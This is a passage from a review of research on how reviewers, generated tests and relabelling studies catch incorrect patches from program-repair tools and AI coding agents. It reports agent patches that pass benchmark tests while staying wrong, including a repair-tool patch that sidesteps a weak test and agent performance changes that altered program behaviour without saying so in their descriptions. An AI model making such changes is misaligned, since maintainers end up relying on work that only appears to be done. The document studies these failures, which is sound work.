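The researchers also recorded what caused each of the 77 differences. In 36 cases, the agent and the developers had made the same change in different ways, and in 16 their changes had nothing in common. The agent had added behaviour in 21 cases and left something out in only 4. Additions accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. Reviewers can see additions in the diff, so it makes sense to check whether the issue requires each one. But 13 of the 21 additions handled extra situations, such as unusual inputs, and a reviewer could easily mistake these for careful programming.

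### When a differing input doesn't settle the matter

For 51 of the 77 patches, the researchers could not decide whether the patch was right. They had the issue, both patches, the test results and an input on which the two patches behaved differently, but no statement of what the program should do with that input.

One undecided patch was for Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Users could not save certain figures to a file because each figure contained a `canvas` object that Python could not store. CodeStory's agent left the canvas out when saving the figure and set it to `None` when loading it. With the developers' fix, the canvas is still available after loading. It was unclear from the issue whether it should be, and the agent's approach is common.

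Even the reference fix can be wrong. A SymPy function that generates code omitted the comma that Python requires in a one-item tuple, such as `(1,)`. LearnByInteract's agent added a comma only to one-item tuples. The developers' reference fix added one to every tuple, which turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which Python rejects. PatchDiff flagged the agent's patch because it differed from the developers' fix, although the agent's patch is better for empty tuples.

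The uncertain cases make it hard to say how many of the 877 patches were wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate 11%. They assume that the 260 flagged patches include the same share of incorrect ones as the sample, which gives about 74. They then add 23 patches that failed the full test suites but that PatchDiff had not flagged. If all the uncertain patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. PatchDiff may also have missed some errors, since it only detects differences that its tests trigger.

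A project's maintainer might have settled some of the 51 cases because they know how people use the software. But reviewers normally have neither a reference fix nor an input that shows a difference in behaviour, so they may not realise there is a question to settle.

### Later agents

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran a stricter check on 30 of the highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. The underlying models included Doubao-Seed-Code, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They had a language model write subtly wrong versions of each reference fix, and then write tests that reject those versions. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' 11,041 plausible patches, or 19.8%.

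Some of these rejections may be unfair. Wu and colleagues report that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and that those tests were revised or removed. The count still depends on whether the remaining tests check only what each issue requires. Even the password example is open to some doubt, because the issue asked for a different way of passing the password and, as the paper summarises it, didn't mention passwords stored as numbers.

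*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts a patch as wrong only if a program demonstrates the error. Language models from two families judged plausible patches for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and wrote programs to support their objections. This method confirmed 484 wrong patches. Another 172 were left undecided because models from both families judged them wrong but had no working demonstration.

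Models from the second half of 2026 still produce patches with side effects that the tests don't catch. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 339 benchmark tasks to Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model passed the tests on 81% to 87% of the tasks. For one task, the passing patches used three approaches, two of which brought back a large outside library that the developers had deliberately removed and made the program much slower. A reviewer would need to know the project's history to object to the library.

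Peng and colleagues studied speed and treated every passing patch as correct, so they did not measure how often these models make the errors that PatchDiff detected.

### Four maintainers review agents' patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge agents' patches. It recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

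The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, but could not run the project's automatic checks. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to object to missing tests.

The published figures imply these results for patches that had passed the benchmark's tests:

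| Source of the patch | Reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 265 | About 100 (37%) |
| Human developers | 47 | 32 (68%) |

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. To adjust for this strictness, METR divides the agents' acceptance rate by the human one. It concludes that roughly half of the agents' plausible patches would not be merged.

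For each rejected patch, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- **Core functionality.** The patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code.** The patch damaged another part of the project.
- **Code quality.** The code was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches faulty in their core function. Fewer of Claude 4 Opus's patches failed the tests, and more had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

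A patch with poor code quality can still be correct, so the 63% of agent patches that maintainers rejected were not all wrong. METR also notes that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their patches after feedback. Better instructions might remove many of the quality problems.

The study shows which errors maintainers catch but gives little evidence of which they miss, because METR did not check whether the accepted patches were correct. The closest thing to such a check is the result for the remaining 31 agent patches, which covered 27 issues and had failed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers approved a patch for only one of these issues, and METR blamed the tests for rejecting a valid patch. This suggests that maintainers seldom approve patches with errors that tests can detect, though they may miss more of the errors that tests do not detect.

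### Merged changes that needed another fix

A project's later history can reveal errors that reviewers missed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for follow-up fixes to merged pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

The researchers first searched for bug fixes that the project merged within 30 days after an agent's pull request and that edited at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had such a fix. Many files change often, so a later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change. The researchers therefore used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check whether each fix repaired the agent's change. This left only 203 pull requests (4.5%) with a follow-up fix. A researcher reviewed a sample of the pairs that the model had accepted and agreed with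 90% of the classifications.

Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed a follow-up fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39). Both true rates are probably higher, because the search excluded fixes that came later or changed only other files.

Few signs distinguished the faulty pull requests when the projects merged them. The clearest was the number of commits, or saved steps. Among pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Pull requests with more review activity also had higher odds, perhaps because difficult changes attract more discussion and contain more errors. A long discussion therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers found every error.

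Kraishan measured reverts, which undo an earlier change, over 90 days. The two studies rank the agents very differently:

| Agent | Follow-up fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Codex has the highest rate of follow-up fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. The revert rates are the weaker evidence because Kraishan counted commits whose messages resembled a revert and that touched the file the pull request had changed most, without confirming that they undid that pull request. Some probably reverted other work on the same file. The human revert rate by this method was 11.5%, close to the rates for Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. The follow-up rate for Claude Code is based on only 63 pull requests.

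Neither study is limited to bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests most often concerned documentation, dependency updates and tests. If many of these changes carry little risk, the rates for bug fixes alone could be higher.

These rates also don't measure how many errors reviewers missed, because a merged change may not have been reviewed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Rejections don't show how many errors reviewers caught, either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found an identifiable failure by the agent in only 126 of them (36%). Another 110 were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the other 117 had no clear explanation.

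### Side effects found by running merged changes

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of errors that projects accepted. They ran 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Such a change should normally not alter the program's results, so the old version shows what results the new one should produce. This avoids much of the uncertainty in the PatchDiff study.

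The researchers generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new versions. The results differed for 24 of the 30 changes. Ten of these differences were intended or harmless, but in the other 14 cases the agent had changed the program's behaviour without mentioning it in the description. Ten of those 14 changes caused a failure or a different result on inputs that the code was supposed to handle.

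These are some of the ten:

| Part of the program | What went wrong after the change |
|---|---|
| Lookup in a Java data structure | A faster search missed a key if the user had added keys in descending order. |
| Limit on how often clients can send requests | A blocked client could get through once more than 1,024 clients were active. |
| Access permissions | A failed condition on one role could hide a permission inherited from another. |
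| Statistical calculation | A faster formula became inaccurate for numbers far from zero, with errors of up to 13%. |
| Storage for types of component | The program raised an error on the 32nd type. |

A reviewer who knew that binary search works only on sorted keys could have found the first error from the diff by checking whether the keys were sorted. The project later fixed that error. The limits of 1,024 clients and 32 types would be harder to notice without working through the code for large inputs.

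The pull requests' own tests included none of the inputs that exposed these errors. The tests were also of little use for judging speed. Of 28 changes whose tests could run on the old version, 17 had tests that also passed on that version, so those tests could not show that the change had made any difference.

One in three of the merged changes had such an error, but this isn't an estimate for agents' work in general. Qi, Li and colleagues chose small, self-contained changes that were easy to run and included a change to a test. The 30 changes came from a collection of pull requests by six agents that ends in October 2025, so they don't cover 2026 models.

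It is also unclear how many of the ten errors a reviewer missed. In projects that merged more than 90% of their other agent pull requests, 97% of the merged performance fixes by Codex had no review from a second person. Some recorded reviews may not have been written by humans either. In one project, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that a group of AI agents had written the review.

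## Wrong patches that researchers labelled correct

Any miss rate depends on how researchers labelled the patches beforehand. Researchers usually have the reference fix beside them when they label a patch, which makes their task easier than an ordinary reviewer's. An error they miss may therefore well be among the hardest to notice. But bias may explain some of their mistakes, because researchers often label patches from tools they built themselves.

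### Thirty-five developers check the labels

Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers, both junior and senior, to judge 189 patches that three research groups had already labelled. The patches came from eight repair tools, and half were Nopol's. The developers saw each patch with the reference fix, the source files and the failing test. They judged whether the patch and the fix were equivalent in meaning, and could answer "I don't know". Each developer had up to an hour for 27 patches, or about two minutes each.

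Five developers judged each patch. All five gave the same verdict on 118 patches, calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. A majority agreed on all but two, both of which the researchers had labelled correct. The other 187 divide as follows:

| Researchers' label | Majority said wrong | Majority said correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Undecided | 9 | 0 |

If the majority was right, the researchers missed 10 of 152 wrong patches (7%) and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones (6%). The 10 misses make up 23% of the 43 patches in the table that the researchers labelled correct. For 6 of those 10, all five developers said the patch was wrong. The developers took longer over patches where their verdict differed from the researchers', which suggests these patches were harder to judge.

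Le and colleagues measured how consistent the developers were with two scores. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label 80% of patches wrong, choosing them at random, they will agree on 68% of patches (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which corresponds to a kappa of 0. The developers' average kappa was 0.691. With 68% chance agreement, a pair would need to agree on about 90% of patches to reach that kappa.

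The other score, Krippendorff's alpha, makes a similar correction but can leave out missing answers. Le and colleagues treated "I don't know" as a missing answer and got 0.734. Both values count as "substantial" agreement on one common scale but only "fair" on a stricter one. Neither score measures accuracy, because five people who make the same mistake agree perfectly.

### A stopwatch that stops too early

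One of the disputed patches was for `StopWatch`, a Java class that measures elapsed time. If a user suspends the watch and later stops it, the stop time should be the time at which they suspended it. According to Apache Commons' *StopWatch* bug report, the faulty version overwrote that time with a new one when stop was called after suspend.

The developers' reference fix records a time only if the watch is still running:

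```
if running_state == RUNNING:
    stop_time = now()
```

Nopol's patch records a time only if there isn't one yet, which the program represents as −1:

```
if stop_time == -1:
    stop_time = now()
```

The two conditions usually give the same answer, because a running watch normally has no stop time. The exception is a split, which reads an intermediate time while the watch keeps running. A copy of the class in Apache Turbine, a Java web framework, shows that `split` stores the intermediate time in the same variable. If the watch starts at 0 seconds, the patches record these stop times:

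| What the user does | Reference fix | Nopol's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 30 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| Suspends at 10, stops at 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Splits at 10, stops at 30 | 30 | 10 |

The group that built Nopol labelled this patch correct, but the outside developers called it wrong. The error is hard to see because the name `stop_time` doesn't suggest that a split also sets it, and the diff doesn't show the function that contains the code for `split`.

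### A correlation that disappears

The researchers had left undecided another patch, for a Java function that calculates p-values for correlations. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two variables were unrelated. The Apache Commons bug report, *PearsonsCorrelation.getCorrelationPValues() precision limited by machine epsilon*, describes very small p-values that were returned as exactly 0. The function subtracted a probability from 1, and when that probability was extremely close to 1, the computer rounded the difference to 0. The developers' fix calculates the small probability directly.

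The generated patch leaves this formula alone. It changes the earlier step that fills a table with the correlation of every pair of variables, and adds a condition to the line that writes each value's mirror image:

```
out[i][j] = corr
if 1 - n_vars < -1:
    out[j][i] = corr
```

The patch passes for the following reasons:

1. The condition is true only when there are more than two variables. With exactly two, the program skips the last line, and that entry in the table stays at 0.
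2. The failing test uses two variables that are almost identical. Hipparchus, a mathematics library with a later copy of the test, shows that it checks only whether one p-value is above 0. That p-value comes from the skipped entry.
3. A correlation of 0 gives a p-value of 1, which is above 0, so the test passes.

The patched program reports no evidence of a relationship between two nearly identical variables. With three or more variables, the patch changes nothing, so the original fault remains.

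Le and colleagues cite this patch as hard to judge by hand. Substituting 2 for the number of variables shows that it is wrong, but a reviewer would need a reason to try that. A simpler warning sign is that the number of variables has nothing to do with rounding.

### Developers who changed their minds

Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority on a patch and asked them to look at it again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. A first verdict can therefore be a mistake that a second look corrects. But they didn't ask anyone in the majority to reconsider, so it is unknown how many people would have switched the other way.

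Of the three who kept their answers, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one objected to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the patch and the reference fix had similar intentions. The 2018 version of the paper shows part of that last patch, which is Nopol's `escapeSingleQuote` condition from Apache Commons Lang. Xuan and colleagues had also counted it as correct, but the majority apparently called it wrong.

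The dissenter may well have been right. The patch behaves like the reference fix as long as every caller gives the two settings involved the same value, and the one caller shown in the paper turns both off. Whether the patch is correct then depends on whether the function is judged by itself or as the library uses it.

### What generated tests caught

Le and colleagues also tried to find the wrong patches automatically. They used DiffTGen, which aims its tests at the differences between a patch and the reference fix, and Randoop, which calls a program's functions in random sequences. They conclude that such tests caught fewer than a fifth of the wrong patches, but by their own counts the two tools together caught 51 of the 152 (about a third). DiffTGen caught 27 (18%) and Randoop caught 31 (20%), and there was little overlap between them.

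The developers had spent about as long on those 51 patches as on the others, so the tests didn't just pick out the easy cases. Four of the 51 were patches that the researchers had labelled correct or left undecided.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, got much better results. They collected 638 plausible patches that 14 repair tools had produced for bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Other researchers had labelled 257 of the patches correct and 381 overfitting. Ye and colleagues generated about 4.5 million tests by running the developers' repaired programs and recording the programs' behaviour. They flagged any patch that failed one of these tests.

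The tests exposed 274 of the 381 overfitting patches (72%). Most of the improvement came from Evosuite, a test generator designed to run as much of the code as possible. It exposed 248 patches, compared with Randoop's 118. The tests also checked whether each program raised the right errors, while DiffTGen compares only output values.

### Ten labelling errors and six false alarms

Of the 257 patches labelled correct, 160 were identical to the reference fix apart from layout and comments, and none of these raised an alarm. Sixteen of the other 97 raised one. Ye and colleagues inspected those 16 and concluded that 10 were wrong, and the researchers who had labelled those 10 agreed. Five of those researchers said they had overlooked the inputs in question or given them too little thought.

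The 10 wrong patches came from six different tools:

| What the program did on the new inputs | Patches | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a wrong result | 4 | Jaid, jGenProg, Nopol, SimFix |
| Failed to raise an error | 2 | Nopol, SimFix |
| Raised an error it should not have raised | 2 | ACS, Nopol |
| Ran out of memory | 2 | CapGen |

The jGenProg patch also failed to raise an error in some tests. So about half of the patches did not raise errors exactly when they should have, and a person comparing two pieces of code can easily forget to check this.

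The table describes symptoms, but the paper gives less detail about the mistakes in the code. Nopol repairs only conditions, and ACS specialises in them, so four of the ten patches probably contain a wrong condition. The two CapGen patches put the right statement in the wrong place. Ye and colleagues don't show the code of the remaining four.

Both CapGen patches repair a function that reads a text pattern one character at a time. The developers added the statement `next(pos)`, which moves to the next character, inside a condition:

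```
if escaping_on and c[start] == QUOTE:
    next(pos)
```

CapGen added the same statement just above the condition in one patch and a line earlier in the other, so the program moves on whether or not it has found a quotation mark. The program ran out of memory on ten of the generated inputs. Ye and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could detect the memory problem just by reading the patch. But a reader could reject the patch without predicting it, just by noticing that the statement now runs every time.

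The StopWatch patch seems to have been in this collection too, but it isn't among the ten. Its error appears only if a test calls `split` before `stop`, and the result depends on the clock. Ye and colleagues had to discard tests whose results varied from run to run, which may have removed the ones that could have exposed the error.

The other six alarms were false:

| Why the test failed | Patches |
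|---|---|
| It set an accuracy limit to a negative number, which makes no sense | 1 |
| The right kind of error came from a different function | 2 |
| The result differed in its seventeenth digit, because the developers' version looks up stored values | 1 |
| The reference fix and the patch treated an invalid value differently | 2 |

In one of the last two cases, the generated patch was arguably better than the developers' fix because it reported an invalid number that their fix silently ignored.

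Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.3%, or 6 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Someone who receives an alarm would care more that 6 of the 16 alarms (38%) were false. A failing test is a reason to look at a particular input, but a person still has to decide what the program should do with it.

### Students recheck 174 patches

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, collected 185 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Le and colleagues' study had already covered eleven of them, and Wang, Wen and colleagues dropped the two that had failed there. They gave the 174 patches not covered by that study to 27 third-year computing students. Three students compared each patch with the reference fix.

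The students rejected only six patches, two of them unanimously. But most of the patches needed no judgment because they were identical to the reference fix. This was true of 132 of the 177 patches that remained at the end, while the other 45 differed. If the eight discarded patches also differed from the reference fix, 8 of 53 differing patches, or 15%, had labels that failed the recheck.

Four of the discarded patches had a condition that differed from the developers' version. Two others, both generated by CapGen, put a statement outside a condition when it belonged inside. Judging by the description, these are the same two patches that ran out of memory in Ye and colleagues' tests, so students caught this error by reading.

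They missed others. They accepted one of Nopol's patches that Ye and colleagues' tests later showed to be wrong. They also accepted a patch for a function that adds two complex numbers, and here the researchers themselves disagree. The developers' version first checks that the second number exists, then returns "not a number" if either value is invalid:

```
check_not_null(rhs)
if is_nan or rhs.is_nan:
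    return NaN
```

The generated patch has the same lines but puts the existence check last. Wang, Wen and colleagues argue that the order makes no difference. According to Ye and colleagues, the order matters when the second number is missing. In that case, the developers' version raises the specific error listed in the function's declaration. The patched version tries to read the missing number before checking that it exists, and raises a different error. If the first number is invalid, the patched version returns "not a number" without raising an error.

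Ye and colleagues' tests did not expose this error either. The researchers found it only when they went through the 81 differing patches that the tests had not flagged. Two of those patches, which had the same code, contained the error, bringing the number of wrong patches they found to 12.

The three studies overlap in the patches they used, but they give a similar picture:

| Study | Patches labelled correct | Differed in text from the reference fix | Later judged wrong |
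|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 45 | Not reported | 10 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 185 | 53 | 8 |
| Ye and colleagues | 257 | 97 | 12 |

In the last two studies, about one in eight to one in seven "correct" labels were wrong where the text differed. The rate could be higher for other patches, because these researchers had published their patches and labels for anyone to check.

### A correct patch that the developers rejected

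A reference fix can also mislead people into rejecting a good patch. An example is Chart-3, the third bug in Defects4J from the charting library JFreeChart. The program stores a series of values with its minimum and maximum. When a user copied part of a series, the copy kept the minimum and maximum of the whole series, even if those values were not in the copied part.

The developers' fix clears both limits as soon as the copy is made. The generated patch changes the function that adds a value to a series, which is more than 400 lines away. With this patch, the program recalculates the limits from the values in the series each time it adds one. The program builds the copy by adding values one at a time, so the correct limits replace the old ones.

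Several repair tools produced this patch, and people disagreed about it:

| Who judged the patch | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Researchers behind the tool Arja | Correct |
| Researchers behind the tool DeepRepair | Overfitting |
| Researchers behind jGenProg | Undecided |
| Outside developers in Le and colleagues' study | Wrong |

Ye and colleagues discussed the patch by email with the researchers behind DeepRepair and jGenProg, and all of them concluded that it was correct. Wang, Wen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a very similar patch by tracing the function calls. DiffTGen had reported a difference from the reference fix, so in this case both the majority and the generated test seem to have been wrong.

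A careful reviewer would be suspicious of the patch because it is far from the reference fix, looks nothing like it, and does extra work every time the program adds a value. To accept it, a reviewer has to read three functions and work out how they interact, which is difficult in two minutes.

### What could settle the matter

Chart-3 shows that a majority vote can be wrong. Voting corrects occasional slips, but it makes an error more likely when a patch misleads most reviewers. If five people judge a patch independently and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the patch is so misleading that each person has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time.

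If most labellers mistake a wrong patch for a correct one, it enters the data as correct. Approving it then counts as the right decision, and rejecting it counts as a false rejection. Published miss rates therefore probably leave out some of the errors that reviewers find hardest to spot.

A counterexample is an input on which the patch gives a wrong result. It is stronger evidence than a vote because anyone can run it. Ye and colleagues had one for each of their ten confirmed labelling errors, and the researchers concerned accepted them. A counterexample works only if people agree on the right result, however. Wang, Pradel and Liu had inputs on which coding agents' patches behaved differently from the reference fixes, but they could not decide whether 51 of 77 patches were correct. A patch can also be wrong when nobody has found a counterexample, as the complex number patches show.

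Written requirements can show which result is correct. The declaration of the complex number function names the error to raise when a number is missing, which supports Ye and colleagues' view. Le and colleagues suggest going further and giving each program a complete formal specification, a mathematical description of what it must do. A verification tool could then try to prove that a patch meets the specification for every input.

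Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, checked patches from seven repair tools against formal specifications and found that about 59% were correct. They argue that neither tests nor manual checks can establish that a patch is correct. However, few real projects have the formal specifications this approach needs, and a specification can itself contain mistakes.

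No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. From this, *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) concludes that overfitting is unavoidable in program repair without full specifications. No method can work for every patch, but people can still settle many individual cases. For the StopWatch patch, calling start, split and stop in that order is enough.

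## How detection varies with the reviewer's expertise

An experienced reviewer ought to catch more wrong patches than a beginner, but experience can mean years of programming, good knowledge of the programming language, training in security, or familiarity with the project. A reviewer may have some of these without the others. For example, someone who has programmed for 20 years may be new to the project.

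Comparing miss rates from different studies can't show which kind of experience matters. The students in Papotti and colleagues' study missed errors less often than the participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, most of whom were software developers. But the students were judging changes to a highlighted line and knew that tools had generated them, whereas the other group had to read five files and received no warning. A fair comparison requires people with different backgrounds to do the same task on the same patches.

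### Novices and experts repair the same five bugs

In one such comparison, *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to repair five real bugs, four in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter Rhino and one in Apache Commons Math. For each bug, a participant received either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches, generated by PAR and GenProg. Both patches passed the tests. Students and developers in an earlier study had ranked them, and Tao and colleagues called the preferred patch "high-quality" and the other "low-quality". They warned participants that a patch might not fix the bug.

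Tao and colleagues print the patches and describe what each repair should do. All five low-quality patches are wrong by those descriptions, although the quality labels themselves don't mean correct or wrong.

| Aid | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 52 of 109 (48%) |
| High-quality patch | 82 of 116 (71%) |
| Low-quality patch | 37 of 112 (33%) |

Seventy-two participants reported how long they had used Java, and Tao and colleagues counted anyone above the average of 4.4 years as an expert. Experts repaired bugs correctly 60% of the time with only the method's name, 76% with a high-quality patch and 45% with a low-quality one. The 15-percentage-point drop with a low-quality patch was the same as for participants overall. Novices gained more from a high-quality patch, rising from 44% to 74%, which almost closed the gap with the experts.

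In the statistical analysis, each extra year of Java experience raised the odds of a correct repair by about 13%. But the effect of a patch did not differ significantly with years of Java experience, or between students and engineers, so there is no sign that experience protected people from bad patches. This evidence is weak, because even the overall harm from low-quality patches was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors (p = 0.09), and a difference in that harm between novices and experts would be harder to detect.

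The comparison between students and professionals has another weakness:

| Participants | Number | Patches submitted | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 44 | 216 | 220 |
| Software engineers | 28 | 68 | 140 |
| Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks | 23 | 53 | 115 |

The engineers' odds of a correct repair were about 2.8 times the students'. However, the students worked in a supervised room and attempted nearly all of their bugs, while the engineers worked online and submitted patches for only half of theirs. If the engineers skipped the bugs they couldn't solve, the figure overstates their advantage.

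An incorrect repair in this experiment doesn't necessarily mean that the participant missed an error in the generated patch. Participants wrote their own patches, and more than half of those given only the name of the buggy method also repaired it incorrectly. The researchers think few participants copied the patch they were given, because those with patches took nearly as long as those without.

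The type of error seemed to matter for one Rhino bug, where the low-quality patch deleted everything inside a loop. Participants who received it did as well as those who received no patch. Tao and colleagues suggest that the deletion looked too simple and made people suspicious.

### A wrong suggestion in front of 40 students

In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) used newer tools and checked more carefully which patches were correct. Their 40 participants were graduate students and final-year undergraduates in computer science. Each tried to repair four bugs, chosen at random from nine in Defects4J, and had about 30 minutes per bug.

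Every participant worked once without a suggestion, once with the reference fix, once with a correct patch from a tool and once with an overfitting one. The researchers did not say which was which, but did say that passing all the tests didn't necessarily mean that the bug was fixed. These were the results:

| Suggestion | Submitted a correct patch | Submitted an overfitting patch | Submitted a patch that failed a test | Submitted nothing |
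|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitting patch from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows add up to more than 80 because the tool's correct patch for one bug was identical to the reference fix, and the researchers counted those nine attempts in both rows.

Eladawy and colleagues report that an overfitting suggestion cut the odds of success by 65%. The success rate itself fell by less, from 37.5% (15 correct patches in 40 attempts) to 20% (8 in 40). The raw counts give a 58% drop in the odds, from 15:25 to 8:32, and the 65% comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people and bugs. This result is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The rise in overfitting submissions, from 6 to 27, is much clearer.

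Those 27 submissions amount to 67.5% of the attempts with an overfitting suggestion. This adoption rate may overstate how often participants missed the error, since they had half an hour to produce a repair and may have thought a doubtful patch was better than none. Some did have doubts, and one wrote that the suggestion treated the symptom and not the disease. On a scale of 0 to 10, participants rated the quality of the overfitting suggestions 6.05 on average and that of the tools' correct suggestions 8.75, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

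Programming experience made no significant difference to whether participants submitted a correct patch, how fast they worked, or how well their ratings separated good suggestions from bad. Eladawy and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that novices may already be well equipped to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. It could also mean that experience did not help participants resist a wrong patch.

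The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit from experience. Each of the 40 participants saw only one overfitting suggestion. If half of them had been novices and half experienced, the researchers could have expected to detect only a very large difference, roughly 85% of novices submitting overfitting patches compared with 45% of experienced participants. Participants had 1 to 41 years of experience, with a median of 6, but all were students and half had used Java for less than two years.

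The published results combine all nine bugs, so they don't show which errors people miss most often. Separate results could have shown this because the bugs differ. The correct repair deletes code in two of them, two lack a null check, two use the wrong comparison, and one uses the wrong variable.

### Understanding the bug

The participants did differ in whether they understood the bug. Eladawy and colleagues asked them to explain its cause after each attempt. Participants failed to show that they understood the bug in 27 of 89 attempts with a correct suggestion and in 30 of 40 with an overfitting one. A correct patch probably helps explain the bug, while a wrong one can point to the wrong cause.

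Participants who didn't understand the bug were about as likely to submit a wrong suggestion as a correct one:

| Suggestion | Attempts without understanding | Suggestion submitted as the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 20 (74%) |
| Overfitting | 30 | 23 (77%) |

These 23 submissions would account for most of the 27 overfitting ones, leaving at most 4 among the 10 people who received an overfitting suggestion but understood the bug. The numbers are small, and causation could run the other way, because somebody who accepts a patch quickly has little reason to work out what went wrong. Understanding the bug is also not enough by itself, as Böhme and colleagues' participants wrote many wrong patches.

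Spending more time does not make up for a lack of understanding. In *Program Repair*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave eight bugs to 20 graduate students, some of whom had worked as professional developers. Four students worked without aid, and 17 of the 18 patches they wrote that passed the tests were correct. Reports from repair tools helped other students repair more bugs but lowered the share of their patches that were correct. When a report contained a wrong patch, students took longer but were still easily misled.

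### Language skill and security training

A reviewer can know the language well without knowing what a particular program is supposed to do. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, Java experience did not predict who would find the wrong limit. Tao and colleagues found that years of Java experience helped, but their participants had to write a repair, which takes more knowledge of the language than reading one. Cambronero and colleagues had 12 participants, too few to compare by skill in C.

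Security knowledge may matter more than general programming experience, at least for errors that depend on a specific fact, such as the weakness of MD5 in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Programmers with long experience in other areas wouldn't necessarily know that fact. Papotti and colleagues gave all their students the same security training, so the students' votes can't be used to measure how much it helped. Measuring that would require trained and untrained reviewers to judge the same patches. Some of the patches would need to be correct, since training might also make reviewers reject more correct patches.

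### Judging patches to unfamiliar code

Almost everyone in these experiments was new to the code. Researchers have argued since 2014 about whether such people can judge a patch at all. The dispute began with the study that introduced PAR, which was also the source of Tao and colleagues' quality labels. In that study, 17 graduate students and 68 developers, none of whom worked on the projects concerned, took part in a ranking exercise. For each bug they saw three anonymous patches (the reference fix, PAR's and GenProg's) and ranked them from 1, the most acceptable, to 3. These are their average rankings for two of the five bugs and for all five together:

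| Bug | Ranked by | Reference fix | PAR | GenProg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Math 280 | Students | 1.33 | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| | Developers | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Rhino 114493 | Students | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| | Developers | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| All five | Students | 1.72 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| | Developers | 1.81 | 1.82 | 2.36 |

The researchers concluded that PAR generates more acceptable patches than GenProg. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, objects that the participants couldn't have known which patches were acceptable. To judge a patch, a reviewer has to understand the bug report, trace the failure to its cause and anticipate side effects, which often means running the program. Monperrus thinks this is hardly possible in about half an hour with unfamiliar code, and that the participants were really rating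 whether the patch "looks good".

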